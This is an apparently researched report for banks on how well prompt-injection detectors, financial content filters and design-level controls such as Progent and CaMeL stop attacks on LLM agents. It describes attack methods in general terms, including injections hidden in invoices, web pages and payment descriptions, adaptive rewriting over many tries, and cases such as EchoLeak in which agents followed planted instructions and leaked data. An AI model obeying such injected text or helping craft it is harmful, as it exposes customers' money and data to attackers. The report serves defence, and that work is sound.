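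Detection rates varied just as widely. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in a test made of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in one of the agent tests. Liu found 1,116 examples from the first test in PIGuard's public training data. They included none of the exact attacks used for scoring, but they had the same kind of attack in the same kinds of document. Liu found no such overlap for the Horizon-Labs detector, which did best on both agent tests. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless tool results. However, it caught only 37.7% of injections in the test of emails, tables and code.

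Detectors can also flag long harmless texts as attacks. *PIShield* (2025), which presents a detector that reads an LLM's internal signals instead of the text alone, reports that several competing detectors had extremely high false positive rates on such texts. A bank that wants to screen loan agreements should test detectors separately on long documents.

Liu's tests used simulated tools and left out closed commercial detectors, so a bank cannot use the results to decide which product to buy. But a bank can easily copy the method by recording what its own tools return during normal work, running each candidate detector on the recordings and counting how many tasks it would have stopped.

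### Unlicensed advice and inside information

A bank also wants to stop some text that contains no injection, such as an assistant's recommendation to buy a particular share. Content filters for this purpose work like the detectors above, but developers train them to recognise harmful subjects instead of attacks. Most general filters cover subjects such as violence, hate and crime.

Gehrmann and colleagues, mostly from the financial data company Bloomberg, tested whether such filters recognise financial harms. At four events, participants tried to get unacceptable answers from systems that answer questions about finance. At least three trained annotators labelled most of the resulting 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs. The researchers then ran four open filters on them. As supplied, the filters caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe inputs and 1% to 12% of the unsafe outputs.

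The researchers also added descriptions of the financial categories to the filters' instructions. The table gives the highest detection rate for unsafe inputs among the four filters. Any alarm counts as a detection, even if the filter named the wrong category.

| Category | Filters as supplied | With added descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Investment advice and help with transactions | 32% | 73% |
| Misconduct, including use of non-public information | 43% | 56% |
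| Disclosure of confidential information | 14% | 24% |
| Personal data | 41% | 41% |

The improvement on investment advice came from a filter called ShieldGemma, but with the added descriptions it also flagged 32.8% of 649 ordinary business questions, compared with none before. A bank could hardly use a filter that blocked a third of ordinary questions. The filters date from 2023 and 2024, and the study covers capital markets; rules on advice may differ in retail banking. Still, the results give banks good reason not to assume that a general safety filter will enforce financial rules.

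Advice can also build up over a conversation even if no single sentence recommends anything. A customer might ask about bonds, then risk, then tax, and the answers together could amount to a personal recommendation. Li, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Between the Lines*, tested LLM judges on conversations of this kind at the asset manager BlackRock. Without examples, the judge recognised 54% of the short conversations that contained such advice and 42% of the long ones. With six similar labelled conversations in its instructions, it recognised 83% and 84% respectively.

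LLMs wrote and labelled the conversations, so the test partly measures whether one model agrees with another. The main measure was the detection rate, which cannot show whether the examples also made the judge flag more innocent conversations.

In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a filter on financial rules. They used an LLM to extract prohibited conduct from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, and financial experts helped sort it into 35 subcategories. The LLM then wrote questions that broke the rules and a permitted counterpart to each. For example, it paired a question about how to falsify accounts with one about how to spot falsified accounts. These pairs train the filter to respond to a question's intention instead of its vocabulary.

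FinGuard scored an F1 of 90.2 out of 100 on questions and 85.4 on answers in a test of 1,020 expert-labelled questions and answers. GPT-5.1, a much larger general model, scored 74.3 and 64.1. The result for answers is better evidence that FinGuard works. About 73% of the test questions broke a rule, so a filter that flagged every question would score 84.3, higher than every general model in the comparison. Only 31% of the answers broke a rule, so flagging all of them would score 47.2.

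Dou and colleagues also adapted FinGuard to ten policy documents it had not been trained on, which raised its F1 from 68.4 to 93.6. All 100 test questions broke a rule, so the higher score means only that FinGuard detected 88% of violations instead of 52%, and the test could not measure false alarms. FinGuard covers only Chinese rules and the Chinese language, and its developers did not test it against general jailbreaks. A bank outside China could use the method but would have to start from its own regulator's documents.

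In 2.9% of the expert-labelled pairs, the question was acceptable but the answer broke a rule. A filter that inspects only customers' questions would miss all of these, so a bank worried about unlicensed advice also has to check the assistant's answers.

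## How well do AI firewalls stop prompt-based attacks?

Researchers measure the attack success rate as well as the detection rate, because a model may ignore an injection that the detector missed, and an attacker may rewrite one that the detector caught. In most of the tests below, the attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal.

The same filter can block nearly every attack in a fixed test but very few in an adaptive one. In a fixed test, researchers write the attacks in advance and try each one once, while in an adaptive test the attacker can revise the attack after each failure, often dozens of times.

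### Fixed attacks on a simulated bank account

AgentDojo is a widely used test of injections against agents. It simulates an agent with access to a user's bank account, Slack messages, travel bookings or office files. Each of the 949 cases in the full test pairs an ordinary request, such as paying a bill, with an injection hidden in something the agent has to read, such as the bill itself.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, used AgentDojo to test a filter they call the Sanitizer, an LLM placed between the agent and its tools. It receives the user's request and each tool result, removes anything that looks like an injection, and passes the rest to the agent. Several of the researchers work for the software company ServiceNow.

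AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 57.69% of cases against a GPT-4o agent with no defence, and in none with the Sanitizer. ProtectAI v2, the open detector that flagged many harmless tool results in Liu's study, reduced the rate to 7.95%. But the filters also kept the agent from completing some legitimate tasks. With no attacker present, it completed 83% of its tasks without a filter, 74% with the Sanitizer and only 41% with ProtectAI v2.

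Two cheaper defences change the context without filtering it. Repeating the user's request after each tool result left an attack success rate of 27.82%, and marking tool results with special characters left a rate of 41.65%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a second filter, the Minimizer, which removes unnecessary data from a tool call before the tool runs. With the Minimizer alone, 18.15% of attacks still succeeded, mostly because it can stop an agent from sending out private data but not from taking other harmful actions.

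They reported the banking cases separately, using a different fixed attack that tells the agent which tool to call. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on their corrected version of AgentDojo.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 87.5% | 86.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 6.5% | 41.7% | 35.7% |
| Repeated request | 19.9% | 93.8% | 90.3% |
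| Marked tool results | 24.3% | 83.3% | 86.3% |
| Minimizer | 22.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 70.8% | 81.5% |

The Sanitizer seems to do better under attack than without one, but this is probably noise. The banking part has only 16 different user requests, so one failure changes a run's completion rate by about six points. The result that no attacks got through is more reliable. It also held in the banking cases when two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, replaced GPT-4o, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B let through only 0.7% of attacks.

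The Sanitizer is slow because an LLM has to rewrite every tool result. A full run of AgentDojo without attacks took 511 seconds with no filter and 1,697 seconds with the Sanitizer. A bank might accept this delay for an agent that prepares payments, but a customer waiting for a chat reply would notice it.

### What was wrong with the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found errors in the tests. In some AgentDojo cases, the injection replaced the contents of the bill the user wanted to pay, so the agent could not have completed the task even if it resisted the attack. Other cases counted a task as failed if the recipient's inbox had gained more than one message, even if one was exactly what the user had asked for. After the researchers fixed these errors, the undefended agent completed 72% of its tasks under attack, up from 61%.

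A second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, had a worse flaw. It added the attacker's tool to the list of tools the agent had chosen, then counted any use of that tool as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose all its tools, the success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure whether the agent still does its job, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The researchers advise against using either benchmark.

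These errors mostly made agents look weaker than they were. The attacks are also easy to recognise, which makes filters look more effective than they are. Many attacks use fixed tags or well-known phrases, and some newer models resist an "enhanced" attack better than the plain version because the enhanced one is so obviously malicious.

The researchers built a harder, three-stage test and ran it on AgentDojo's Slack cases. They began with a standard attack. Where it failed, they tried seven templates that disguise an injection as routine information. Where those also failed, an LLM rewrote the attack up to ten times, based on which defence was in place and how that defence had responded.

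The attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from 0 to 30%. The templates, which involve no adaptation, accounted for 12.5 of those 30 points. PromptArmor, another LLM-based filter, did much worse. The attack success rate against it was 0.47% in its published AgentDojo results and 75.5% in the harder test.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues call the Sanitizer's robustness strong. That is fair compared with PromptArmor, but a bank could hardly give payment tools to an agent that fails three times in ten. Using an LLM as a filter also carries a risk. In one failure, the Sanitizer recognised an encoded attack as suspicious but still decoded the text and passed it to the agent in plain English.

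### Three studies of persistent attackers

An automated attacker can try many more than ten rewrites. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to 800 tries per case against each of several defences, including four detectors. The researchers' employers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked agents that browse the web, testing one of them both with and without a detector. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, an AI search company. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tried to extract secrets from a chatbot in nine set-ups. The lead researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

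The conditions differ enough that nobody should rank the filters by comparing one study's percentages with another's.

| | Nasr and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Deep and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Indirect injection in tool results | Indirect injection in web pages | Direct injection in the chat |
| What the attacker learns | The agent's output, plus the detector's score and verdict | What the agent did and which parts of the goal it missed | The chatbot's replies |
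| Tries | Up to 800 per case | Up to 64 per case | 10 per round, for up to 500 rounds |
| Model behind the filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and two open models | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own safety filters off |
| What counts as success | The agent carries out the attacker's task | The answer or the simulated system meets conditions set in advance | The reply contains a secret or another exact piece of the hidden instructions |

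### Four detectors against 800 tries

Nasr and colleagues used 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and office suites. They skipped the banking suite because they considered it less realistic for today's agents. An LLM proposed new versions of each attack, a second LLM rated how close each had come to succeeding, and the program kept the most promising ones for the next round.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with those for GPT-5 Mini in the last column. PIGuard is Li and Liu's classifier. The median includes only cases in which the attacker eventually succeeded.

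| Filter | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

Three of the four detectors lowered a persistent attacker's success rate on Gemini by only 6 to 10 percentage points. They raised the median number of tries from 13 to between 21 and 30, which is a small obstacle for a computer program. PIGuard was the most effective, but it blocked so much that the agent completed barely half as many tasks as before.

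Google's Model Armor is the tested defense closest to what a bank would buy, because it is a commercial service. It only reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 30% to 28%, even though the attack is public and a supplier could have trained for it. Google may have improved the product since 2025, and a bank can set its own thresholds. Still, a bank should probably run this test before signing a contract, since it could do so in an afternoon.

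With no filter, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. With the Protect AI detector, the adaptive attack succeeded in 81%. The researchers left out some attacks on this detector because it had mistaken the data that the attacker wanted to steal for an attack and removed it. The two percentages therefore cover different cases, and the higher one doesn't mean that the detector helped the attacker.

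The search attack used more information than most attackers would have. To test people with less information, Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place.

The researchers could compare the contest with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on each combination, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison slightly favours the participants, because up to several hundred of them attacked each combination and the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

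Most individual attack submissions failed. By a stricter count, which also required the agent to finish the user's task, the share that succeeded against the Protect AI detector ranged from about 0% with GPT-5 to 32.5% with a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. For some models, the share was higher with the detector than without it, most likely because different people entered the two challenges. These percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector works.

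The study also covered jailbreaks, but only tested defences built into the model or its instructions. One defence adds an automatically optimised instruction to the context, and another trains the model to break off harmful answers. On a standard set of harmful requests, such as requests for help with weapons, an attacking model that learned from its own failures succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. A bank worried about unlicensed investment advice faces an attacker who is easier to deal with, but developers have trained its model much less thoroughly to refuse such requests.

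Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several detectors did not solve the problem either. They left out designs that set an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack would have failed in most of the selected cases.

### Injections collected from real web pages

Researchers wrote the injections in AgentDojo. Chen and colleagues instead collected most of theirs from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote the rest of each page to protect people's privacy, left the injection unchanged, and made a copy without the injection for comparison. The collection has 38,675 pairs, of which 32,187 contain an injection from a live website.

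BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector trained to flag pages that contain prompt injections. It was tested in front of an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When it flags a page, the agent receives a notice that the page was blocked and continues its task. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections. Because the agent alone already resisted most of those injections, the detector reduced their success rate only from 4% to 1.37%.

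Next, an automated attacker revised each injection that had failed. It could change the injection's wording, format and position, but not the rest of the page. The table shows how the success rate on the same 1,024 tasks grew.

| | No detector | BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| First try | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Within 8 tries | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Within 64 tries | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Within 64 tries, goals that change something in the system | 82.13% | 66.67% |
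| Tasks completed, no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector slowed attackers, raising the average number of tries from about 10 to 17, counting each failure as 64 tries. Its advantage shrank from 19 points after eight tries to 9 after 64. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 were on pages that the detector had passed as clean.

The attacker's goal matters for a bank. The detector lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points for attacks that required the agent to change something, such as sending a message. Attacks that only required the agent to give the user a false or harmful answer still succeeded 91.29% of the time against the guarded agent. The false log-in request in the Bunq test was an attack of this second type.

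In 182 of 194 successful attacks that changed something, the guarded agent also completed the user's task. A customer who got the right answer would have no reason to suspect an attack.

Results on this collection probably overstate how well detectors work. A classifier first flagged most of the pages, and they stayed in only if leading LLMs agreed that they contained an injection, so injections that no model recognised were left out. The detector also trained on pages from the same collection, so a bank could expect a lower detection rate on its own invoices and payment descriptions.

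### The output check that never failed

In the study with the most encouraging result, Deep and colleagues gave a chatbot hidden instructions that contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An LLM attacker then sent ten messages per round and based later messages on whatever had partly worked.

Most of the nine set-ups relied on the model itself for protection, for instance by telling it never to reveal credentials or by ranking the bank's instructions above the user's. One used an input filter similar to a simple AI firewall, which checked prompts against a list of patterns and then ran an LLM classifier. Another used ordinary application code to block any reply that contained text from the hidden instructions.

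The input filter was the first defence to fail badly. By round 39, after at most 390 messages, the attacker had obtained a reply containing all three secrets or nearly everything the researchers were looking for. The defences that relied on the model lasted 49 to 277 rounds. The output check let nothing through in three runs of 500 rounds, a total of 15,000 attacks.

However, this test had a narrow goal, and the scoring method almost guaranteed the result. The researchers counted a leak only if the reply contained the exact text of one of the secrets, the chatbot's hidden name or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. The output check blocked replies that contained exact text from the same instructions. A reply that paraphrased the instructions, or spelled out a token letter by letter, could have passed the check and would not have counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge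 this gap and suggest adding a second check based on meaning.

The test does show that an attacker's prompt cannot override a rule enforced by ordinary code. A bank can use such a rule to block anything it can list in advance, such as access keys and its own standing instructions. The rule cannot block all customer data in the context, because the assistant has to tell customers their balances. It would also let through a fake login request. The researchers' simplest advice is to keep secrets out of the model's context, so that no filter is needed to protect them.

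The combined defences did better than the headline result suggests. With every defence on except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. None of the 23 leaks contained a complete secret in plain text, because the highest score was 0.10 and a single secret would have scored 0.30. Combining several weak defences seems to have been worthwhile, at least for the one goal of protecting secrets.

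The study also shows that a short test can be misleading. One defence placed the security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions. It had leaked only a fragment of text after 25 rounds, which a supplier could have presented as a success, but after 277 rounds it had leaked the secrets.

### Would a real attacker get this much feedback?

Attackers outside a laboratory usually have less to work with. The detector's score stays on the bank's servers, and a blocked customer may be told only to rephrase the question. The bank can also suspend an account that repeatedly triggers the filter. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attacker generous resources, as security researchers have long done. They test whether anyone can break a defence, regardless of difficulty, so their percentages don't predict how often a bank's filter will fail in ordinary use.

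Several results suggest that taking away the attacker's feedback would help less than a bank might hope. The contest participants couldn't see the detector's score and still beat every combination. Nasr and colleagues also tested MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a different task to reveal injected tool calls. An attacker that didn't know how MELON worked succeeded in 76% of cases, compared with 95% for one that knew its design. In the study by Deep and colleagues, the attacker had only the chatbot's replies, which any customer can read.

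An attacker can also test injections without touching the bank's systems. PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 are free to download, so anyone can run them privately, see their scores, and keep trying until an injection passes. If a bank uses a commercial filter, the attacker may be able to test against it by opening an account with the same supplier.

A customer assistant gives attackers an even better place to practise. Someone who opens an account at the bank can send payments to it from another account, with an attack written in the description, then ask the assistant about recent transactions and read the answer. If the attack works through the answer, the attacker needs no other feedback. The median number of tries against Model Armor was 22, which would cost 44 cents at two cents a transfer. The bank might notice 22 odd descriptions arriving in one account, but only if someone has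 set up its monitoring software to check for them.

The objection is much stronger for staff tools. A fraudster who hides an injection in a complaint letter cannot read the summary on the employee's screen, and may not know which model or filter the bank uses. Most attempts would then resemble first tries, which fail far more often. When Chen and colleagues attacked seven models without a filter, the original injections succeeded in only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. But an attacker could prepare on a similar set-up. For 284 of the 1,024 tasks, the adaptive attacker found a successful injection against all seven models, which suggests that some situations are dangerous whichever model the bank uses.

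Detectors are therefore most useful against careless and opportunistic attackers, who reuse text that has worked elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues also recommend them for this purpose.

### Filters outside the laboratory

EchoLeak is the best-known failure of a filter in a widely used product. The security company Aim Security disclosed this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files, in June 2025. An attacker only had to send the employee an email containing an indirect injection. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the injection could make it send data from its context to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

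The email got past Microsoft's classifier for catching such injections. The attack also relied on weaknesses in how Copilot handled links and images. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. Like the Bunq test, EchoLeak was the work of researchers, so it proves that the attack was possible but not that criminals used it.

Deep and colleagues mention a similar case from March 2026, called ShadowPrompt, in which a visit to a malicious web page was enough to inject instructions into Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome and take the user's data. They argue that this sort of flaw requires a change in the product's design because a better-worded prompt would not fix it.

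The collection by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence that people outside research do plant injections. Earlier counts of incidents left open the possibility that few had tried. After removing duplicates, Chen and colleagues examined about 1.09 million suspicious pages and judged that 58,036 of them (5.3%) contained a working injection. The share among ordinary pages must be far lower, because software had already picked out the suspicious ones. The collection does not show who wrote the injections or whether anyone lost money.

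The attacks also change over time. Attempts to give the model a new role rose from 21% of the distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. New combinations of technique, position and goal also appeared in each quarter of 2026. A bank that doesn't update its detector for a year will be relying on one trained on the previous year's attacks.

Chen and colleagues also tested outside detectors on these pages, but only with fixed attacks. Jev 1.13, a dedicated classifier from September 2026, did about as well overall as GPT-5.5 acting as a judge, and it wrongly flagged 12% to 14% of clean pages. It could not process about a tenth of the pages in their original web format because they were too long. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate of the general models and wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages, and a bank would find either error rate hard to accept.

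### How well the newest models resist on their own

Some of the protection, perhaps most of it, comes from the model behind the filter. When Chen and colleagues ran their adaptive attack on seven models without a detector, the success rate after 64 tries ranged from 31% to 95%.

| Model | Original injection | After up to 64 tries | Goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
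| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The results in the first column poorly predict those in the second. Kimi K2 resisted the original injections almost as well as GPT-5.5 did, but the attacks in the second column succeeded against it in 95% of tasks. A bank that tested the two models only with fixed attacks would have found little difference between them.

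In the table, Claude Sonnet 5 with no filter let through 31% of attacks, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard let through 84% on the same tasks. For a bank using a small, cheap model, switching to a more resistant one might stop more attacks than adding any detector, though it would also cost more to run. The study did not test a resistant model combined with a detector.

Deep and colleagues found a similar spread among models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three secrets in a single reply.

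For three models whose system cards date from September 2026, Chen and colleagues report results only for fixed attacks. They asked each model whether a page contained an injection, then separately gave it a task that involved reading the same page. GPT-6 Astra identified the injection when asked but followed it during the task on 1.59% of pages, compared with 12.66% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5.

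Those percentages measure a milder outcome than the first column of the table. An LLM judge decided whether the model's answer or tool calls had followed the injection, whereas the adaptive test required the attacker's goal to be met in full. The models were also told to finish everything without asking for confirmation, an instruction a sensible bank would not give. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 19.74% on the milder measure, although the original injections reached their goal in only about 2% of its tasks.

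Across 15 models, 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones it had flagged when asked directly. A bank could therefore catch many of these by using the same model separately as a judge, if it could tolerate the false alarms. The study did not run its adaptive attack on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, so it cannot show how long they would resist a persistent attacker.

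## What limits the damage when an attack gets past the filter?

Suppose a bank's finance department has an agent that pays suppliers. An employee selects an invoice, and the agent reads it, finds the supplier, amount and account number, and prepares a payment. An attacker sends an invoice containing an indirect injection. The filter misses it, and the model follows the attacker's instructions. The software around the model determines how much harm this causes.

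In the worst design, the agent always has access to a general payment tool, a tool for editing supplier records, an email account and a web browser. The attacker could then send money to any account, redirect a real supplier's future payments and email other companies' invoices to an outsider.

### Narrow tools and a check on every call

This agent needs only two tools, one that reads the selected invoice and one that prepares a payment, so the bank can remove the others. The bank can also make the payment tool accept a supplier's number from the bank's own register instead of an account number. The tool would then look up the account itself, so even a completely misled model could not enter the attacker's account.

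The bank can also tie permission to the task. When the employee selects an invoice, the agent gets permission to read that invoice and prepare one payment for it, and the permission ends with the task. IT Finanzmagazin's *Zero Trust greift bei KI-Agenten zu kurz* (2026), by Thomas Boele of the security company Check Point, recommends such limits to banks. Boele also wants software to check, for every action, who gave the agent its task and whether the request fits the task.

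A policy check applies these limits. Before a tool runs, ordinary software compares the call with written rules, then allows it, denies it or sends it to a person for review. The table shows rules a bank might choose for the invoice agent. The amounts are invented.

| Tool call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read the invoice the employee selected | Allow |
| Read any other invoice | Deny |
| Prepare a payment of up to €5,000 to a registered supplier, matching a purchase order | Allow |
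| Prepare a larger payment, or one that doesn't match the order | Review |
| Prepare a payment that takes the day's total above €20,000 | Review |
| Pay an account outside the register | Deny |
| Open a link from the invoice | Deny |

These rules apply regardless of the invoice's wording. Unless a reviewer makes a mistake, a misled agent can prepare at most €20,000 of payments a day, all to suppliers the bank already knows. Without the daily limit, an attacker could split a large sum into many payments of €4,999.

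A bank can test its rules by assuming that an attack has already fooled the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a way to do this in AgentDojo, the simulated test from the previous section. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software adds the attacker's call, so the result reflects the rules instead of the model's ability to resist. The method works for the 609 of AgentDojo's 949 cases in which the attacker's goal involves a tool call.

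### Progent: rules that can only get stricter

Hand-written rules suit an agent with one job, but a general assistant receives too many kinds of request for them to cover. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an LLM to write rules for each request. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on the details of the call, such as a list of permitted recipients. Ordinary software enforces the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then receives an error message and can continue its task.

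The LLM writes the first set of rules after reading only the user's request, which the researchers assume is honest. During the task, the agent may find that it needs another tool, so the LLM can propose new rules. By then it may have read hostile text. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old rules P with the new rules P′. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the change is a narrowing when

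A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies a change to the agent's permission rules if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't. Any other change needs approval. This guarantees that the agent's permissions can't expand without approval, however badly an injection has fooled the models.

In tests with fixed attacks on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%.

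The guarantee has a gap that could easily affect an agent that pays invoices. When an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice, the account number may appear only in the invoice, so the first rules may have to allow payment to any account. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, a new rule that permits payments only to that account would narrow the existing rules, so Progent would apply it without anyone's approval. The bank can close this gap with a permanent Progent rule that forbids payments to accounts outside its supplier register. The LLM's rules cannot override permanent rules.

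*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on an LLM to ignore malicious instructions when it updates the rules. The criticism is fair if a bank automatically approves every expansion of the rules, but weaker if a careful person reviews each one.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading the invoice

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a stricter design called CaMeL in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, CaMeL divides the work between two LLMs. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "read the invoice, extract the supplier and amount, prepare the payment". A quarantined model reads the invoice and fills in the values. It has no tools and cannot send instructions to the planning model. Separate software, the interpreter, runs the program and makes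 the tool calls.

An injection in the invoice therefore cannot add a step to the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines AgentDojo's 144 banking cases to measure this protection. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment when the user had asked for a summary. Separating the two models normally defeats those attacks.

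In the other 47 cases, the program might already contain a step the attacker could use. If it includes a payment, the attacker only has to change the payee. To address this, CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it, and a policy checks these labels before each tool call. The policy could accept an account number from the bank's register and reject one that the quarantined model found in an email.

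The protection depends on an honest request, correct labels and software that tracks every way one value can influence another. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. If a program skips a step because a balance is high, skipping it reveals something about the balance. But CaMeL updates a value's label only when a step runs, so it can treat the resulting value as public. CaMeL also doesn't track the software that restarts a failed program, and repeated restarts could leak a secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues have a competing design, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, acknowledges that it inherits the tracking gap. It adds that untrusted data can still affect which planned branch the program takes.

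### When the document decides the payment

These designs are weakest when a user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on a tracking system with computer-checked proofs of its security properties. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked it to read a text file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request.

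Randori can mark certain untrusted values as acceptable before it reads anything, which makes such tasks possible. When the researchers removed this ability, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer do the legitimate task. CaMeL's designers had seen the same payment case in their own tests and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

Tracking where data came from cannot solve this problem, because a genuine payment request and a forged one come from the same untrusted file. The bank needs to check the request against information from another source. Finance departments already compare invoices with purchase orders and supplier records, and an agent's payment tool can do the same in ordinary code.

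Some harmful payments would still pass because the agent's rules allow them. For example, a dishonest supplier could bill for goods it never delivered, using its real account and staying within the order. The Progent paper treats attacks of this kind as out of scope, and it leaves out two AgentDojo attacks that merely steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. The same invoice could fool a human clerk, but an agent could process hundreds of such invoices before anyone noticed, which is another reason for a daily limit.

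How an employee words a request also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to outside text. Against an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini, a fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when a document determined the whole action, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". It succeeded 63.9% and 43.3% of the time in the two groups where the user had at least named the action. A bank could therefore give employees a form with fields for the supplier and amount instead of an open text box.

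### The June 2026 study of adaptive attacks

Filters that did well against fixed attacks often failed once the attacker could adapt. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues asked whether the same would happen to controls that work outside the model. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of control.

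Under their protocol, the attacker knows the bank's policy in full and may optimise the attack's wording automatically, disguise where data came from, manipulate the person who approves actions, and look for indirect leaks of the kind found in CaMeL. Researchers should measure the attack success rate, the share of tasks completed, the number of approval requests and the extra computation required.

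The first run covered only a small part of this. It tested Progent on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo task groups, with three repeats. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, served both as the agent and as the LLM that wrote Progent's rules. The adaptive attack used a single hand-written template that presented the attacker's action as necessary and already authorised, to try to get the LLM to add it to the rules.

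| Attack success rate | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office files and email | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The office tasks don't test Progent, because the attack failed on them even without it.

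For banking, the success rate nearly doubled, from about four successes in 216 attempts with the fixed attack to about eight with the adaptive one. The researchers call the change smaller than one standard deviation, but the difference of 1.8 percentage points is larger than both standard deviations they report, 0.7 and 1.3. Even so, there were too few successes to justify much more than a larger test.

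The study didn't test automatically optimised attacks, stronger models, or any of the other designs, including CaMeL. It also didn't test attacks that use only the tools the agent is already allowed to use, such as a forged invoice. The most important question for a payment agent, whether it is protected against such attacks, is therefore still open.

AutoDojo partly fills this gap by using an LLM to revise each injection over six rounds. The LLM was given only the success rates of earlier versions. Against GPT-4o-mini, the revised attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 28.0% with the PIGuard detector and 7.7% with Progent. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested. AutoDojo provides better evidence than the June study, which used a single template, but six rounds is a mild test compared with the 800 tries that broke the filters in the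 previous section.

### The cost in completed tasks

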